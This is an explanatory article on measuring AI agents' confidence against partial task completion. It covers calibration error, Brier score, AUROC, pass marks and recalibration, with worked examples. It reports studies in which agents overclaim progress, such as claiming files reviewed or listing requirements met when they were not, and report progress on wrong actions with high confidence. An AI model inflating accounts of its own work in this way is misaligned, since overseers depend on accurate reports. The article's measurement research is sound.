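# Scoring an AI agent's confidence when its task is only partly done

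## An agent's confidence and the label it is scored against

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a database, with little or no human help. Many agents can also give a confidence estimate, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how well an attempt has gone or will go. These estimates could help a person decide when to rely on the agent's work and when to check it, but only if they match what the agent achieved. When an agent finishes only part of its task, what it achieved can be recorded in more than one way.

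Suppose an agent has to prepare a slide deck that meets five requirements. It meets four of them and reports a confidence of 0.8. An evaluator who counts only complete success records a 0, and the squared difference between confidence and result is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. An evaluator who counts the share of requirements met records 4/5 = 0.8, and the squared difference is 0. The same work and the same confidence therefore get different scores depending on how the evaluator measures success, which raises the question of which measure to use.

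Agents often finish only part of a task. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, built 110 browser tasks that each end in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The best agent fully succeeded on fewer than 3% of them, yet it scored about 35% to 70% on three measures of partial success. If it had reported a confidence of 0.5 on every task, it would have looked far too confident when scored against complete success but roughly right when scored against partial success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the agent missed at least one file it had to review in 67.9% of file-review runs, even when surfacing a single line counted as covering the whole file.

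### Runs, graders and labels

A run, also called a trajectory, is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final state. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chain of actions by the agent, observations returned by tools or users, and states of the environment. An agent that books flights might ask for the customer's ID, query a database, read the reply, then make the reservation.

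A grader is the program, model or person that judges the run, and the label is the value it assigns. Evaluators treat the label as the truth when they score a confidence estimate. The label can depend on what the grader checks. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. Many tasks need several checks. In the slide-deck tasks of Gill and colleagues, a program can check the order of the slides and the colour of the title, but a model has to judge whether an image suits the theme.

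The evaluator then has to combine the checks into a label. Anthropic lists a binary rule (every grader must pass), a weighted rule (the combined score must reach a threshold) and hybrids of the two. The evaluator can also use the combined score itself as the label, as a completion score between 0 and 1. The run itself does not determine which of these options is right.

### Where the confidence number comes from

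An estimator is a method for producing confidence estimates, and four kinds are in common use. Stated confidence is a number that the agent, or another copy of the same model, writes down when asked. Token-probability estimators average the probabilities that the language model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) it generated, usually over the whole run. Agreement between samples is how often several runs of the agent on the same task reach the same result. A trained predictor is a statistical model, fitted to earlier runs with known labels, that turns features of a new run into a probability.

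*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes a logistic regression trained on binary success labels. Its inputs are 48 features computed from a run's token probabilities, such as how they shift from step to step. Training the same regression on the share of requirements met would produce different estimates, so the choice of label affects this kind of estimator before any evaluation begins.

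Each kind has practical limits. Oh and colleagues point out that most frontier models do not consistently expose their token probabilities, that repeated sampling takes too much compute to be practical on long runs, and that stated confidence tends to inflate as the agent's context grows. Stated confidence also depends on when it is collected. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates before, during and after coding runs, and the averages differed widely for the same tasks.

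### Calibration and expected calibration error

An estimator is calibrated if, among all the runs to which it gives confidence c, the average label is c. When the label is complete success, the average label is the success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) puts this as "80% confidence should yield 80% success". Calibration is a property of many runs, so one failed run at confidence 0.8 does not show that an estimator is miscalibrated. Even if the estimator is calibrated, one in five such runs should fail.

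Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. The evaluator sorts runs into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and mean label in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all runs:

ECE = Σ (runs in group ÷ all runs) × |mean label − mean confidence|

In an example with ten runs, the label is complete success. The estimator gives five runs a confidence of 0.8, and three of them succeed. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.4, and one of them succeeds. The gaps between success rate and confidence are |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.2 and |0.2 − 0.4| = 0.2, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is their average here, is 0.2.

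In practice, confidence takes many values, and the evaluator chooses how to group them, often into ten groups of equal width. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the number of groups and how they are divided can change which method scores best. Kaddour and colleagues found gaps between confidence and success rate that are too large for the choice of groups to explain. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed proposed fixes on 100 software tasks, its confidence averaged 73%, but 35% of the fixes worked. Its ECE was 0.42.

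### The Brier score

The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the mean squared difference between confidence c and label y over n runs, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (c − y)²

In the ten-run example, the five runs at 0.8 contribute 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.40, and the five at 0.4 contribute 1 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.00. The score is 2.40/10 = 0.24.

Squared error has a property that makes it useful for training as well as for measuring. If a run has true success probability p and the estimator reports c, the expected squared error is

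p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it vanishes when c = p. An agent with a 0.3 chance of success can expect an error of 0.21 if it reports 0.3 and of 0.46 if it reports 0.8. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when reporting the true probability gives a better expected result than any other report. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses this score as a training reward. At each step the agent states its confidence that the run will eventually succeed, and the reward depends on the squared error between that confidence and the final binary outcome.

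### Discrimination and AUROC

Discrimination is about order. An estimator discriminates well if better runs get higher confidence than worse ones, whatever the actual numbers. The usual measure for binary labels is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen successful run got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting one half:

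AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (successes × failures)

The ten runs contain four successes and six failures, which makes 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the failure has the higher confidence in 2, and the two are equal in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random confidences would give 0.5 on average.

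The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only strictly higher confidence, so ties get no credit and the score here would be 12/24 = 0.5. The documentation of their evaluation software, Princeton's *Methodology*, includes the half credit for ties. The difference can be large for stated confidence, because models often repeat the same values. Kaddour and colleagues found that nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's estimates after a run were close to 100%.

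An agent's confidence often distinguishes success from failure poorly. Oh and colleagues tested two token-probability estimators and stated confidence on simulated customer-service tasks, using two models, and found AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69.

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) credits the Brier score to Brier (1950), the pairwise reading of AUROC to Hanley and McNeil (1982) and ECE to Naeini and colleagues (2015). The standard forms of all three measures are defined for labels of 0 or 1. The ECE and Brier formulas work unchanged with labels in between, but AUROC needs either a pass mark or an extension to pairs with unequal labels.

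### Why a constant can be perfectly calibrated

Four of the ten runs succeeded. An estimator that reported 0.4 for every run would put all ten in one group with mean confidence 0.4 and mean label 0.4. Its ECE would be exactly 0, which means perfect calibration. Its AUROC would be 0.5 because every pair is a tie, so its scores would not rank successful runs above failed ones. The table compares this estimator with the original and with a rescaled version that reports 0.6 in place of 0.8 and 0.2 in place of 0.4.

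| Estimator on the same ten runs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.8 or 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Rescaled (0.6 or 0.2) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Constant (0.4) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The original estimates and the constant tie on the Brier score. The original estimates separate good runs from bad ones but are too high, while the constant has the right average but doesn't separate the runs. Because the Brier score combines calibration and separation, it can hide differences that show up in ECE and AUROC. Rescaling that keeps the estimates in the same order can correct their values but cannot improve the AUROC. Kaddour and colleagues saw this in real data, where a simple rescaling of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01 but left the AUROC at only 0.58.

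Near-constant estimators appear in published results. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports tests of several estimators on a small DeepSeek coding model that solved 35.6% of its Python tasks. After calibration, the token-probability estimator had a near-perfect ECE of 0.002. But its AUROC was only 0.520, and its Brier score of 0.230 was almost exactly the 0.229 (0.356 × 0.644) that a constant confidence of 0.356 would get. A trained predictor that used the model's internal activations had a worse ECE, 0.040, but a better AUROC, 0.784, and a better Brier score, 0.179. Choosing between the two by ECE alone would favor the token-probability estimator, even though it barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

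A constant forecast can score better on ECE than a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), always predicting 0.5 gives an expected ECE that shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate, while honest, informative forecasts give at least 1/3. This happens because the groups are too small. If every forecast has a different value, each group holds one event, so a forecast of 0.7 misses by 0.3 or 0.7 even if 0.7 is the true probability. Wider groups reduce the effect. The example is one more reason to report ECE together with a measure of discrimination.

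### The same formulas with other labels

None of these formulas specifies what the label y stands for, and recent studies define it differently. Hathidara uses eventual success. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses whether the task was feasible, and applies ECE, the Brier score and AUROC to a stated probability that completion is warranted. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) keeps a continuous label and takes the score the agent predicted for itself minus its actual score.

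In *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated household robot lists the requirements it believes it has met, and its confidence is the probability it gives that this list is exactly right. If the agent with the slide deck listed exactly the four requirements it had finished and gave that list a confidence of 0.8, the label would be 1 and the squared error 0.04.

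## What the confidence number claims

When an agent reports 0.8 for a run, the number can stand for several different things. If the task has five requirements, the agent may mean any of these:

- The run has an 80% chance of complete success, that is, of meeting all five requirements.
- The run has an 80% chance of reaching a pass mark, for example four requirements of five.
- The expected completion score is 0.8, so the agent expects to meet four requirements on average.
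- The agent's own account of the run, such as its list of the requirements it has met, has an 80% chance of being right.

The right confidence number for a run depends on what the number measures. An agent that knows it has met exactly two requirements should report 0 for complete success and 0.4 for the expected completion score, but close to 1 for the accuracy of its account. The number can also be about the task rather than the run, such as an estimate of whether the task is feasible. An agent can be sure that a task is feasible and still expect to fail at it. *Agentic Self-Awareness* uses feasibility estimates, and half of the 64 retail tasks in one of its tests were infeasible.

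### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents attempt the five-requirement task many times. The steady agent always meets the same four requirements and misses the fifth. The all-or-nothing agent meets all five in 80% of its runs and none in the rest, perhaps because it sometimes opens the wrong file at the start, which makes the rest of its work useless. Both agents have an expected completion score of 0.8, since the steady agent always scores 4/5 and the all-or-nothing agent averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.

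| Quantity | Steady agent | All-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected completion score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of complete success | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chance of meeting at least four requirements | 1 | 0.8 |
| Chance that its account is right, if it always says it met all five | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chance that its account is right, if it lists exactly what it met | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one agent completes the whole task in 80% of runs and none of it in the rest, while another completes 80% of the task in every run. If both report a confidence of 0.8 on every run, the number is correct for both as expected completion. As a probability of complete success, it is correct for the first agent but badly wrong for the second, which never finishes the task. An evaluator who knows only the mean completion score cannot tell which agent produced it.

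Robot experiments have the same problem. *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (2026) scores a robot that has to move four objects. Each object earns up to one point, finishing all four earns a fifth point, and the total is divided by five. A robot that always lifts all four objects but places none correctly averages 4 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.64 without completing the task. A robot that completes the task in 64% of runs and scores zero in the others has the same average.

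The mean does put limits on the completion rate. In the robot task, as in the five-requirement task, a run that falls short can score at most 4/5. If a share s of runs succeed completely, the mean score m is therefore at least s and at most s + (1 − s) × 4/5. Rearranging gives

5m − 4 ≤ s ≤ m

with a floor of 0. For m = 0.8 the limits are 0 and 0.8, so the steady agent and the all-or-nothing agent sit at the two ends. For m = 0.95 they are 0.75 and 0.95. The mean score narrows down the rate of complete success only when it is close to 1, and longer tasks make this harder. With twenty equal requirements, a mean score of 0.95 fits any rate of complete success from 0 to 0.95.

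### Combining beliefs about single requirements

Suppose an agent separately gives each of a task's five requirements a 0.9 chance of being met. The expected share of requirements met is the average of the five probabilities, 0.9. This holds whether or not the failures are connected, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

The chance of meeting all five depends on how the failures fall. It cannot exceed 0.9, the chance of meeting any one requirement. The chance that at least one requirement fails is at most the sum of the separate chances of failure, 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the chance of complete success is at least 0.5. Both limits are attainable:

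| How the failures fall | Expected share | All five met | At least four met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same run | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Independently of each other | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Always in pairs | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always all five together | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Multiplying the five probabilities assumes that the requirements succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue for agents. If an agent saves a slide deck in the wrong folder, a grader may mark every requirement as failed, whereas a badly chosen image affects only one. Averaging the probabilities doesn't require independence, but it gives an expected completion score rather than a probability of complete success. Estimating that probability requires information about how often requirements fail together, either from earlier runs or from also asking the agent about the whole task. The uncertainty about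 complete success grows with the number of requirements. With ten requirements at 0.9 each, the probability of meeting them all could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and assuming independence gives 0.35.

Long written answers pose a similar problem because they usually mix true and false statements. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) splits each answer into atomic claims, each containing a single piece of information, and gives every claim its own confidence and a label of true or false. The label for the whole answer is the share of its claims that are true, which has the same form as a completion score. The experiments tested seven open models on three sets of questions, one of which asked for biographies. GPT-4o extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search.

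Models that looked well calibrated on whole answers did worse on single claims. For Llama 3 8B on biographies, the best estimator sampled further answers and took the share of them that supported a claim. Its ECE was 0.100 for single claims and 0.056 for whole answers, and its Brier scores were 0.178 and 0.033. Part of this gap arises because errors on single claims can cancel out over an answer. If a model overrates one claim by 0.2 and underrates another by 0.2, the two errors cancel in the answer's average. Brier scores at the two levels are also not directly comparable, because the share of true claims in an answer varies less than the truth of a single claim. A claim with a 0.9 chance of being true has an expected Brier score of 0.09 even when the model's confidence is exactly 0.9. For the share of true claims among ten such independent claims, the same confidence has an expected score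 of only 0.009.

Asking about claims one at a time also improved the estimates for whole answers. Llama 3 8B's ECE for whole biographies was 0.387 when it gave each biography a single rating and 0.257 when it rated the claims separately. A single rating for a partly true answer has no obvious meaning, unlike a rating for one factual statement.

An evaluator can apply the same method to an agent's requirements only if each one has a label. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that 30 grade only the whole run, 10 grade milestones, and 4 grade individual turns.

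### One run or many

A figure of 0.8 can also describe how often an agent succeeds when it attempts the same task repeatedly. Meeting four of five requirements in one run gives a completion score of 0.8, while succeeding in four of five runs gives a success rate of 0.8. An agent that meets exactly four of the five requirements in every run has a completion score of 0.8 each time but a success rate of 0, because it never completes the whole task.

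Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give each task a success probability ρ specific to one agent and grader. Each run is like a weighted coin toss that gives 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. An evaluator can't observe ρ directly but can estimate it by running the task N times and taking the share of successes, which has a standard error of √(ρ(1 − ρ)/N). For ρ = 0.8 and five runs, the number Rabanser and colleagues used per task, the standard error is about 0.18, so the observed rate is only a rough guide to ρ.

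Two common measures build on ρ. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. For the all-or-nothing agent and three attempts, they are 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 and 0.8³ = 0.512. The steady agent scores 0 on both, however many attempts it makes. But it scores a perfect 1 on the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, (2 × success rate − 1)², because an agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds. The all-or-nothing agent scores 0.36.

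The number an agent should report also depends on when it reports it. Before a run, the all-or-nothing agent's best estimate of its probability of complete success is 0.8. After the run, it has met either all the requirements or none, so if it checked its work, it should report a number near 1 or near 0. Kaddour and colleagues include this in their definition, which is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task, given the information available when someone asks. That information may be the task description alone, part of a run or a finished solution.

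A good estimate of ρ can still be a poor guide to a particular run. Hathidara rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome, and found that it learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. Detecting this difference requires comparing several runs of each task.

### Why the label has to match the claim

There is a simple argument for scoring a confidence estimate only against the quantity it is about:

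1. A confidence estimate c is a claim about some quantity Y. It says that the expected value of Y, given what the agent knows, is c. For a yes-or-no event, the expected value is the probability of "yes".
2. If such claims are correct, the average of Y among the runs with confidence c is c.
3. An evaluator who uses a different label Z measures the gap between c and the average of Z among those runs.
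4. The averages of Y and Z can differ, so a correct claim about Y can get a bad score and a false one can get a good score.

A fair test of the claim therefore needs the value that Y took in the run. Suppose the steady agent correctly reports a 0 chance of complete success. Scoring that report against the agent's completion score of 0.8 gives a squared error of 0.64, while a false report of 0.8 would have an error of 0.

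The conclusion is slightly too strong, because another label is also fair for testing calibration if it has the same average as Y at every level of confidence. For example, a claim about the success probability ρ can be tested against the results of single runs, because their average is ρ, even though nobody can observe ρ itself. Using single results adds noise but doesn't favour a false claim. An agent that correctly reports 0.8 has an expected squared error of 0.16 against one run and 0.032 against the average of five independent runs. Squared error also rewards reporting the expected value when scores are partial. Complete success and the completion score generally have different averages, so neither can be used as the label for a claim about the other.

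An evaluator may still have good reason to compare an agent's number with an outcome the agent was not estimating. For example, someone who wants to send a slide deck to a client without opening it needs to know the chance of complete success, and may want to test whether the agent's completion estimates predict it. If they predict it poorly, they are unsuitable for this purpose, but that does not show that the agent overstated its progress.

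The first premise is the weakest because it assumes that the number is a claim about something definite. That is doubtful if the request was worded vaguely, if the number was produced without asking about the task, or if someone later adjusted it to fit a label they chose.

### How researchers ask for confidence

Some prompts leave little doubt about what the confidence number means. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), a model reads a Python problem and, without solving it, answers the question "how likely is it that you would solve it correctly?" The prompt specifies a single attempt, so the number refers to the chance of success in one run rather than the chance of succeeding eventually. The prompt also includes a warning that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake, which is meant to encourage careful estimates without telling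 the model to avoid overconfidence.

Other requests are less precise. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to "assess your confidence in the correctness of your answer" on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. Each question has one short answer, so "correctness" is fairly clear. On τ-bench, where agents handle simulated customer requests, they asked for "your confidence in the correctness of your solution". The label is 1 only if the final database matches the target state. An agent that changed a booking correctly but forgot a refund might reasonably call its solution mostly correct and choose a number from 61 to 80, which its instructions defined as "Good confidence, minor doubts". Agents could read such a scale as asking for a rating of the work as much as a probability.

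Kaddour and colleagues asked for "P(success)" before a coding run and "P(correct)" when an agent reviewed a finished fix. The agents' reasons suggest that they were not always estimating the chance of complete success. One reviewer gave a fix an 85% chance of success and explained that "Minor concerns don't affect the main use case", but the fix failed. The reviewer may have misjudged the code, or it may have been estimating whether the main part worked.

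Wording also changes the confidence numbers. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30. Its confidence dropped by 0.11 on working fixes and 0.12 on failed ones, so the new wording lowered the estimates without helping to tell the two apart. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence dropped by 0.05 on working fixes and 0.18 on failed ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's dropped by 0.08 and 0.16. The larger drops on failed fixes suggest that looking for bugs gave these two models useful information, although neither difference was statistically significant.

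A request for confidence can also be clear but concern something other than what the label measures. Oh and colleagues asked at every turn for the probability "that your current response/action is correct". Their tasks had no labels for single turns, so they averaged the answers over the run and compared the average with final success. If an agent takes ten turns and each has an independent 0.95 chance of being correct, the average is 0.95 but the chance that all ten are correct is 0.60. The number of wrong turns a run can contain and still succeed depends on the task, so the average may differ from the probability of success even if the confidence for each turn is accurate. Their AUROCs for stated confidence are easier to interpret than a calibration error would be, because AUROC depends only on how the runs are ranked.

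The same ambiguity can arise when the output is a structured report. *FireWorldBench* (2026) requires a confidence between 0 and 1 with every answer about how a fire behaves, and its Brier score counts an answer as correct only if every required part is correct. An answer with eight of nine parts right gets a completion score of 8/9, but its confidence is scored against 0. A model that reported the expected share of correct parts as its confidence would give 8/9, or about 0.89, and have a squared error of 0.79.

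These examples weaken some conclusions about overconfidence. If the wording allows several interpretations, an agent may score poorly against complete success partly because the question and the label refer to different quantities. Researchers can avoid this by naming the quantity in the request or asking for several quantities separately. But vague wording probably doesn't explain all of the error, because agents also misjudge shares when explicitly asked for them.

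*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that search for information. Each target document is one of 120 Wikipedia articles or 80 machine learning surveys. The agent estimates what fraction of the document's passages it has found so far, and the label is the true fraction. To compare models on identical inputs, the researchers skipped the search, gave each model random subsets of passages, and asked for the estimate. They evaluated six models, most of them small or already dated in 2026.

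Four of the six models had a negative R², meaning their estimates were worse than always guessing the average fraction. Perfect estimates would score 1, and always guessing the average would score 0. GPT-oss-120b did best, with 0.43 on Wikipedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −1.55, which means its mean squared error was about two and a half times that of the constant guess, and it often reported near-complete coverage when it had very little. All six models overestimated when the true fraction was close to zero.

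Kim and colleagues then used held-out examples to put a margin around each estimate, wide enough to contain the true fraction 90% of the time. Even for GPT-oss-120b, the margin on Wikipedia was 0.38 in each direction. An estimate of 0.5 therefore meant the agent had found between 12% and 88% of the passages.

### Numbers that come from tokens or agreement

Token probabilities pose a different problem for the argument because they describe how likely the model was to produce certain text, not its answer to a question about the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reviewing research on confidence, notes that stated confidence and confidence derived from token probabilities measure different things.

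*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compares several ways of turning token probabilities into one number, including their product and their geometric mean, which removes the effect of length. For a 200-token tool call in which each token has a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.13 and the geometric mean is 0.99, but neither is the chance that the call achieves its purpose.

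The score also depends on which turns it includes. Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models on four sets of tool-use tasks and found that this choice can reverse the relation between the score and success. For Qwen3.5-9B on simulated telecom support, the product from the first turn alone had an AUROC of 0.23 for predicting success, while the average of the products over all turns had an AUROC of 0.73. Many of the study's confidence intervals are wide, so the exact values matter less than the lack of a stable relation.

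Agreement between samples also does not measure what people use it for. In one of the study's estimators, a second model reads two runs and decides whether they reached the same outcome, without considering whether that outcome was correct. The steady agent, which misses the same requirement every time, would get perfect agreement but have no chance of complete success.

The objection is correct that these scores are not in themselves statements about the task. Anyone who treats a token score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of something is adding that interpretation. An evaluator can still report an AUROC for the scores, but to report a calibration error, they must first decide what the score is a probability of, and usually fit a conversion from scores to probabilities.

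Stated confidence sometimes also needs converting into confidence in success. Bouchard and Chauhan asked a model whether the run had succeeded, yes or no, and for the probability that this guess was right. If the model answers "no" with a probability of 0.9, the 0.9 is its confidence in its own answer, so its confidence in success is 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. This subtraction works for a yes-or-no guess but not for a list of five requirements.

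### Recalibration to a chosen label

If an evaluator can rescale any estimate to fit any label, it may seem unimportant what the number originally meant. Yang and colleagues use a typical method:

new confidence = σ(a × logit(q) + b)

Here q is the original confidence, logit(q) is ln(q/(1 − q)), and σ is the inverse of logit, which converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. The evaluator chooses a and b to fit earlier runs with known labels, and requires a to be at least 0 so that the order of the estimates cannot reverse.

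After this step the number has a definite meaning, set by the label used for the fit. If the evaluator fitted it to complete success, complete success is also the right label for testing it. The meaning also depends on the mix of runs used for the fit. Suppose half of the earlier runs came from the steady agent and half from the all-or-nothing agent, and both always reported 0.8. Complete success occurred in 40% of these runs, so the fit would replace 0.8 with 0.4, which matches the average across both agents but not the success rate of either one.

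Rescaling cannot always convert one kind of claim into another. Suppose an estimator correctly states the expected completion score for two equally common kinds of run. The first kind always meets four of five requirements, so its estimate is 0.8. The second meets all five half the time and none otherwise, so its estimate is 0.5. The chance of complete success has the opposite order, at 0 for the first kind and 0.5 for the second. Since the rescaling cannot reverse the order, the best it can do is report 0.25 for every run. The ECE is then 0, but the estimates no longer distinguish the two kinds of run.

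### Confidence in the agent's own report

EmbodiedMonitor, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, defines the confidence number precisely. An agent acts in a simulated home, where its task might be to find some bread, eat it and then lie down. In each round it receives a first-person image and a text record of its state and the visible objects, then chooses one of 42 kinds of action or stops. The evaluation program reads directly from the simulator which requirements the agent has met, so no model or person has to judge the run.

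Before the run, the agent predicts which requirements it will have met by the end. During the run, it lists the requirements it has met so far, updates its prediction and classifies the effect of its last action as progress, no change or regression. After the run, it lists the requirements it met. Each report comes with a confidence q. For the lists and predictions, q is the probability of an exact match, with no omissions or additions. For the effect of an action, q is the probability that the chosen category is right.

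Under this definition, a failed run can still produce a correct report. In the slide-deck example, the steady agent can list its four requirements correctly every time, so its confidence should be 1, not 0.8. An agent that has achieved nothing and lists nothing is also correct, but an agent that met all five requirements and listed only four gets a 0.

The study tested eight models: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Each attempted the same 100 tasks: 15 involved simple bodily actions, 25 involved navigation, 25 involved a single object and 35 had several goals. To make self-assessment harder, the study had the simulator sometimes interfere without an explicit error message, for example by making the agent drop an object. This happened 0.92 times per run on average, and about half of the runs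 had none.

All eight models overestimated their progress in the later part of a run. The share of requirements they listed as met exceeded the true share by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Early overestimates were smaller, possibly because an agent that has done little can be right by listing nothing. Later it has to work out which actions succeeded and whether the requirements it met earlier are still met.

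The table gives the lowest and highest values among the eight models. The AUROC compares correct with incorrect reports, pooled over all runs.

| Report | ECE | ECE after rescaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the run | 0.14–0.55 | 0.07–0.13 | 0.72–0.87 |
| Requirements met so far | 0.05–0.23 | 0.04–0.09 | 0.63–0.93 |
| Effect of the last action | 0.06–0.30 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.53–0.83 |
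| Updated prediction during the run | 0.09–0.45 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.72–0.81 |
| List after the run | 0.09–0.35 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.69–0.86 |

The models were generally overconfident even though q was explicitly defined. Their reports after the run were more accurate than their predictions before it, but their confidence had also risen. Their confidence still gave some indication of which reports were right. For most models, this was also true within single runs, where differences between easy and hard tasks cannot raise the AUROC. For the list of requirements met so far, the average AUROC within runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.95.

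Gemini's reports on the effects of its actions had the lowest rescaled ECE in the table, 0.0003. This is another case of near-constant confidence. All the rescaled values fell into one group, and the AUROC was only 0.53.

Many errors came from mistaking activity for progress. In one task, the agent had to wash its face and then eat bread. Instead, it picked up an aubergine and ate it, reporting progress after each action with confidences of 0.99 and 0.96. Such mistakes also affected predictions of the final result. When agents wrongly reported progress and revised their prediction in the same round, their predicted completion rose by 30.6 percentage points on average, while prediction accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

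Requiring an exact match makes the confidence hard to compare across tasks. With one requirement there are two possible lists, and with five there are 32, so an agent has more ways to be wrong on a task with more requirements. The number is also of little use without the list it refers to, since a confidence of 0.95 may accompany a list of all five requirements or an empty list.

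## Complete success and other pass marks

A pass mark turns a completion score into a yes-or-no label. For a run with completion score s and a pass mark t, the label is

y = 1 if s ≥ t, and y = 0 otherwise

A pass mark of t = 1 requires complete success. In the five-requirement slide-deck task, a run passes at t = 0.8 if it meets at least four requirements. Scores on this task move in steps of 0.2, so a pass mark of 0.7 gives the same labels as 0.8.

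A run that clears a high pass mark also clears every lower one, so the chance of passing cannot rise as t rises. An agent contradicts itself if it gives a 0.6 chance of complete success and a 0.5 chance of meeting at least four requirements. The table shows the chance of passing for the steady agent, the all-or-nothing agent, and a third agent that meets each requirement independently with probability 0.9.

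| Pass mark | Requirements needed | Steady agent | All-or-nothing agent | Independent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

Each column's average is that agent's expected completion score, because the share of pass marks a run clears equals its completion score. For example, a run that meets four of five requirements clears four of the five pass marks. An evaluator who picks one pass mark uses only one row of the table.

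The same pass mark can be stricter on one task than on another. A mark of 0.8 allows two misses on a task with ten requirements and one miss on a task with five. On a task with three requirements it allows none, because 2/3 is below 0.8.

### How benchmarks decide that a run succeeded

Benchmarks usually determine complete success by checking the final result of a run. In SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, the agent edits a codebase to resolve a reported issue, and the evaluator runs tests that the agent could not see. The fix counts only if all the required tests pass. On τ-bench, the final database must match a target state, and on question-answering benchmarks, the final answer must match a reference answer.

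Studies can grade answers to the same questions by different rules. Rabanser and colleagues used the 165 validation tasks of GAIA and required an exact match with the reference answer, apart from formatting. Zhang and colleagues used the same tasks but had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade each answer, given the question and the reference answer. An answer of "about 40 km" might fail under the first rule and pass under the second, so an agent could look more overconfident in the first study without behaving any differently.

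A question with one short answer has only one requirement, so its completion score is always 0 or 1. An agent that finds three of the four facts it needs and guesses the fourth wrong scores 0, the same as an agent that finds nothing. A grader that checks only the answer cannot detect the first agent's partial progress.

### What studies find with this label

Research on agents' confidence mostly measures it against complete success. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks require changes to about four files on average. In reviews of finished fixes, the models were typically overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence was 73% and its success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro's figures were 77% and 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's were 61% and 27%.

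The agents also overrated failed fixes more often than they underrated working ones. Across all models and prompts, 62% of the estimates for failed fixes were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for working fixes were below 0.3. Agents that had seen only the task and the codebase distinguished working fixes from failed ones slightly better than agents that had also seen the finished fix. The AUROCs without and with the fix were 0.62 and 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. The study suggests that a plausible-looking fix reassures the agent reviewing it, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

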